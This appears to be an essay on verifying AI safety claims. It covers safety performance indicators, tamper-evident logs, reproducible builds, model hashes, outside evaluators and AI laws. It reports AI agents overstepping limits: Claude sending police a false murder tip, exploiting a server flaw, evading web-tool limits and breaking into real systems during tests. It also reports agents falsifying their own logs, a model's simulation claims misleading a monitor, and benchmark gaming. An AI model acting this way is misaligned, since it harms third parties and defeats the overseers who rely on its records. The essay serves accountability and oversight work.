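Philip Koopman, a self-driving car specialist, advocates using safety performance indicators to find errors in a safety case without waiting for an accident. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, and it tests a claim in the safety case while the system is in use. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

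For the drone whose guard keeps it inside a geofence, the safety case might assume that the guard has to act on at most one flight in 100, and that it fails at most once in every 10,000 times it has to act. Together these give one escape in a million flights. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming that figure directly would take three million flights without an escape. But if the operator finds from a few weeks of logs that the guard acted on 200 of the first 1,000 flights, the first assumption is wrong by a factor of 20, and the estimated risk rises to one escape in 50,000 flights, even though the drone never crossed the fence.

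An indicator could also have tested Boeing's assumption that pilots would react to MCAS in about four seconds. The simulators that airlines use to train crews can measure reaction times with all the alarms sounding. But an indicator can only test an assumption that someone has noticed, so someone would first have had to recognise the four seconds as an assumption worth measuring.

### What makes a log worth trusting?

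A log has to be complete. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. The cockpit recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody stopped it in time after the landing, so it recorded over the event. A log also has to identify the exact version of the system and resist alteration, and someone has to read it. Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify records of their own actions, so a system shouldn't be able to edit its own log.

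Even a log that nobody has altered can be wrong from the start, as it was for thousands of people who ran British post offices. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, which often showed money missing from branches. The Post Office demanded that branch managers repay the money, and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and some went to prison.

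In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause these shortfalls. In one case a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000. The screen froze, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. The court also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds of convictions.

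Protecting the records against alteration would have dealt with the remote changes but would have preserved the three false transfers. Finding those transfers required comparing Horizon with an independent record, such as a cash count or the accounts of the office that received the £8,000. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but the subpostmasters couldn't see it for years. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the subpostmasters who needed that evidence had no access to it.

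### Seventy-two days to find a false tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to their homicide investigators.

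Claude had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but not filling in and submitting forms. The engineers had left a case out of the requirements, as Boeing's engineers had with MCAS.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases, in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, or used link shorteners to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that Anthropic's agents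 also filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the State Department processed. The harm was small, partly because other people's spam filters and application checks worked.

Anthropic had the records all along but had not reviewed them all. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) explains that the company watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally had software review only a sample of the other transcripts afterwards. A company that reviews a random 5% of its transcripts has a 95% chance of missing any single bad one.

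A search for more serious incidents had already shown that reviewers can easily miss something. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. In September it reported a fourth, from January. Anthropic had missed this case in the first search because it didn't realise that the group of transcripts containing it came from tests with internet access. Staff found the case while collecting records for METR's outside investigation, so preparing for that investigation made the record more complete.

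Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out the 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found no other cases as severe as the four. Nearly three weeks after publishing this result, Anthropic discovered the false police tip. This doesn't contradict the result, because the company considers the tip much less severe, but a search that finds no break-ins doesn't establish that the models did nothing else wrong.

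A model used to read records can be misled by what another model wrote in them. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents and found that one type, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5. That model had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor was misled by this. In July, Anthropic had also largely accepted such statements as an explanation of the break-ins. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased and that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. The transcript accurately recorded what the model wrote, but was weaker evidence of why it acted.

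### Fingerprints for files

Computer scientists have good tools for two of the requirements, protecting a log and identifying a version. Both use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns any file into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Anyone can calculate a hash in moments, but nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

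To protect a log, a program can include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, text of entry *n*)

If someone later changes entry 50, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The owner could recalculate them all to hide the change, so the owner needs to send the latest hash regularly to someone they don't control, such as a regulator or a newspaper. An outsider who holds the hash of entry 1,000 can detect a change to any of the first 1,000 entries without having read them. The chain doesn't reveal an event that nobody logged.

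Hashes also help users find out where a program came from. People usually install a compiled program, which they can't easily compare with its source code. Attackers had got into the systems of SolarWinds, a software company, by September 2019. In early 2020 they inserted malicious code into an update while the company was compiling it. The update carried the company's genuine digital signature, which identifies who released a file but doesn't verify what went into it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update.

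A reproducible build closes much of this gap:

1. The developer publishes the source code and lists the exact compiler and other tools.
2. The developer compiles the program and publishes its hash.
3. Other people compile the same source code with the same tools on their own computers.
4. They compare hashes. If these match, the published program corresponds to the published source code, unless everyone's tools share a defect.

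Two untampered builds of the same source code often differ because a compiler has inserted the date or processed files in a different order, so developers first have to remove such differences. Cascadian and Lamb (2025), in *Never Mind the Checkboxes, Here's Reproducible Builds!*, count around 300 contributors and 40 software projects in the community that does this work. Revelations about government surveillance in the 2010s prompted the community to start.

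### Can outsiders check which model was tested?

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, wants to apply these ideas to AI. A system card may describe tests of "Model 4.5", but Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that the Model 4.5 people use tomorrow could differ from today's. Tang proposes that developers should:

1. Publish a hash as part of the name of each model version they release.
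2. Run the tests for the system card inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can sign a statement of which program it is running. The developer would keep complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs.
3. Deposit a copy of the released system with a third party and reveal it on a schedule agreed in advance, for example once public models pose greater risks anyway. Anyone could then check the hash and the transcripts.

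Outsiders could also rerun a test, provided that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Large models often don't, even with randomness switched off, because computers round their sums, so the order of addition can change the total. A typical program calculates (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 as 0.6000000000000001 but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. A busy server may add numbers in a different order from one moment to the next, and a tiny difference in a total can change a word in the answer. Tang's proposal therefore requires software that fixes the order. Before the reveal date, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced an answer, without disclosing the model.

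Tang compares this with proprietary operating systems, which Tang says normally have reproducible builds. That overstates what outsiders can do, since they can't rebuild Windows without its source code. The comparison also fits AI only loosely, because a hash identifies a model without showing how the developer trained it or whether it has a hidden aim. But the first step takes little effort, and it would at least show whether two reports describe the same model.

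The later steps need more development. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. They considered using zero-knowledge proofs and protected processors, repeating a developer's calculations, and attaching sensors to its hardware.

### When test results expire

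A hash of the model alone isn't enough, because a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and tools. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts. The company blamed outdated instructions that a software update had activated for 16 hours, and said the underlying model wasn't the cause. The model's hash would have been the same before and during the episode.

A model's behaviour can change substantially even when its name hardly changes. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. Both figures are worrying, and a reader who applied one version's figure to the other would be badly wrong.

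Suppose a hospital tests a chatbot with 30,000 questions and finds no dangerous answers, which supports an upper limit of 0.01% on how often it gives them. The hospital then rewrites the chatbot's instructions to make the answers shorter, and the new version may leave out more warnings. If the hospital reruns only 300 of the questions and again finds no dangerous answers, the new results by themselves support only a limit of 1%. To keep relying on the other 29,700 results, it has to explain why shorter answers are no more dangerous. If it also lets the chatbot cancel appointments, the old tests provide no evidence about how safely it does so, because the tested version couldn't cancel anything.

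The hospital could store hashes of the model, instructions, filters and tool descriptions with every test result. When one of them changes, software can mark the affected results as out of date until somebody reruns the tests or justifies keeping the results. Aviation has similar requirements for changes to qualified tools. Anthropic adopted a comparable rule for its training environments, the tasks its models learn from by trial and error. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, flagged over 10% as defective, and required a new certificate for each repaired environment before reuse. Human reviewers still dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

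The test environment needs checking too. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in environments that one outside partner had built. The instructions included an unchecked claim that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic now asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also wants them to instruct the model "You should not access the internet" instead of telling it that it has no access.

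### Who checks from outside, and does it change anything?

Some outside evaluators are taxpayer-funded government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Others are non-profits such as METR, which takes no payment from the developers it reviews. Others are companies that charge developers for their work. These companies have the same conflict of interest as financial auditors, because a client that dislikes the findings can hire someone else.

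The developer also usually decides how much an outside evaluator can see. For the review of the break-ins, Anthropic agreed to give METR eight weeks, with a possible extension, and transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and to let Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR. These terms are generous, but they are set by a contract, and another company could offer much worse ones.

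*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how companies and policymakers respond to outside evaluators' findings. It covers 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classifies 211 as adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk, and for 154 of them (86%) it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

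Companies may have acted on some of the findings in the 86%, because the study counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific measure and attributed it to the finding. The study would have missed unannounced repairs, and users can't tell those from inaction either. An airworthiness directive names the defect, the required action and the deadline, so anyone can check whether the FAA has ordered a repair. Most findings about AI models have no comparable record.

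### What the laws require

Stan reports that, after the false police tip, US officials said AI companies must notify the people affected and fix security incidents involving their models. Several laws create more formal duties. A law can make a developer publish a document, report an event, or let others test or audit its work, and these duties give outsiders very different kinds of evidence.

| Law | Publish a document | Report an event | Submit to a test or audit |
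|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | summary of training data; most safety documents go to regulators | serious incidents, without undue delay | the AI Office can evaluate the model |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | safety framework, plus a report with each new model | within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | no |
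| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | safety framework | within 72 hours | no |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | safety framework | safety incidents | annual independent audit from 2028 |

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model, evaluate it with the help of independent experts and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't require the Office to use these powers or to test every model.

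The EU Act also requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants, to log events automatically. Providers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs for at least six months. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, until December 2027 for most of these systems. Six months may be too short. Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August, and a company that deleted its logs after six months might never have found such a break-in.

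Besides requiring publication, California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so developers can be penalised for claims they publish. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

A reporting deadline depends on the event that starts it. A company that must report an incident within 72 hours of learning about it has no deadline for detecting it. In the Philadelphia case, detection took 72 days and notification took nine more, so a faster reporting rule could have shortened only the nine days of notification.

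Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of these developers, according to a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company could pass by setting itself easy rules, much as Windows 2000 earned a high security grade against requirements that assumed friendly users.

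### Disclosure first, or audits now?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks companies should start by disclosing their evidence so that other researchers can debate it and develop standards. She thinks the science is not yet ready for outsiders to verify safety cases, because an auditor needs a clear claim and an accepted way to test it. Companies rarely make such claims about the risk that people lose control of AI, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may also score well on a published test because its training taught it to game the test.

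*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes the law as having a similar purpose, which is to produce evidence for better rules later. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in bad rules, but if they wait, people may come to harm. The report still calls for California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

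Critics can reply that disclosure alone leaves too much to the developer. Companies can't disclose incidents they haven't found, and a company that searches 481 million transcripts will look worse than a competitor that searches none. The Belfer study suggests that publishing a problem often leads to no visible response. Jake Taylor, who set up the US government's centre for AI standards and now runs an AI company, wants tests to begin sooner. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he argues for consistent checks against public safety benchmarks, using standardised tools open to anyone. Cotra's worry about gaming applies to these benchmarks, especially if developers know the questions in advance.

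I find Cotra's argument convincing for hidden aims, where an auditor today would mostly be certifying someone's opinion. It is much weaker for record-keeping, because an auditor can already check whether a sandbox blocks internet access, whether a log has gaps and whether the model on sale has the same hash as the one in the system card. The auditor could also plant a harmless forbidden action in a company's transcripts and measure how many days the company takes to notice it.
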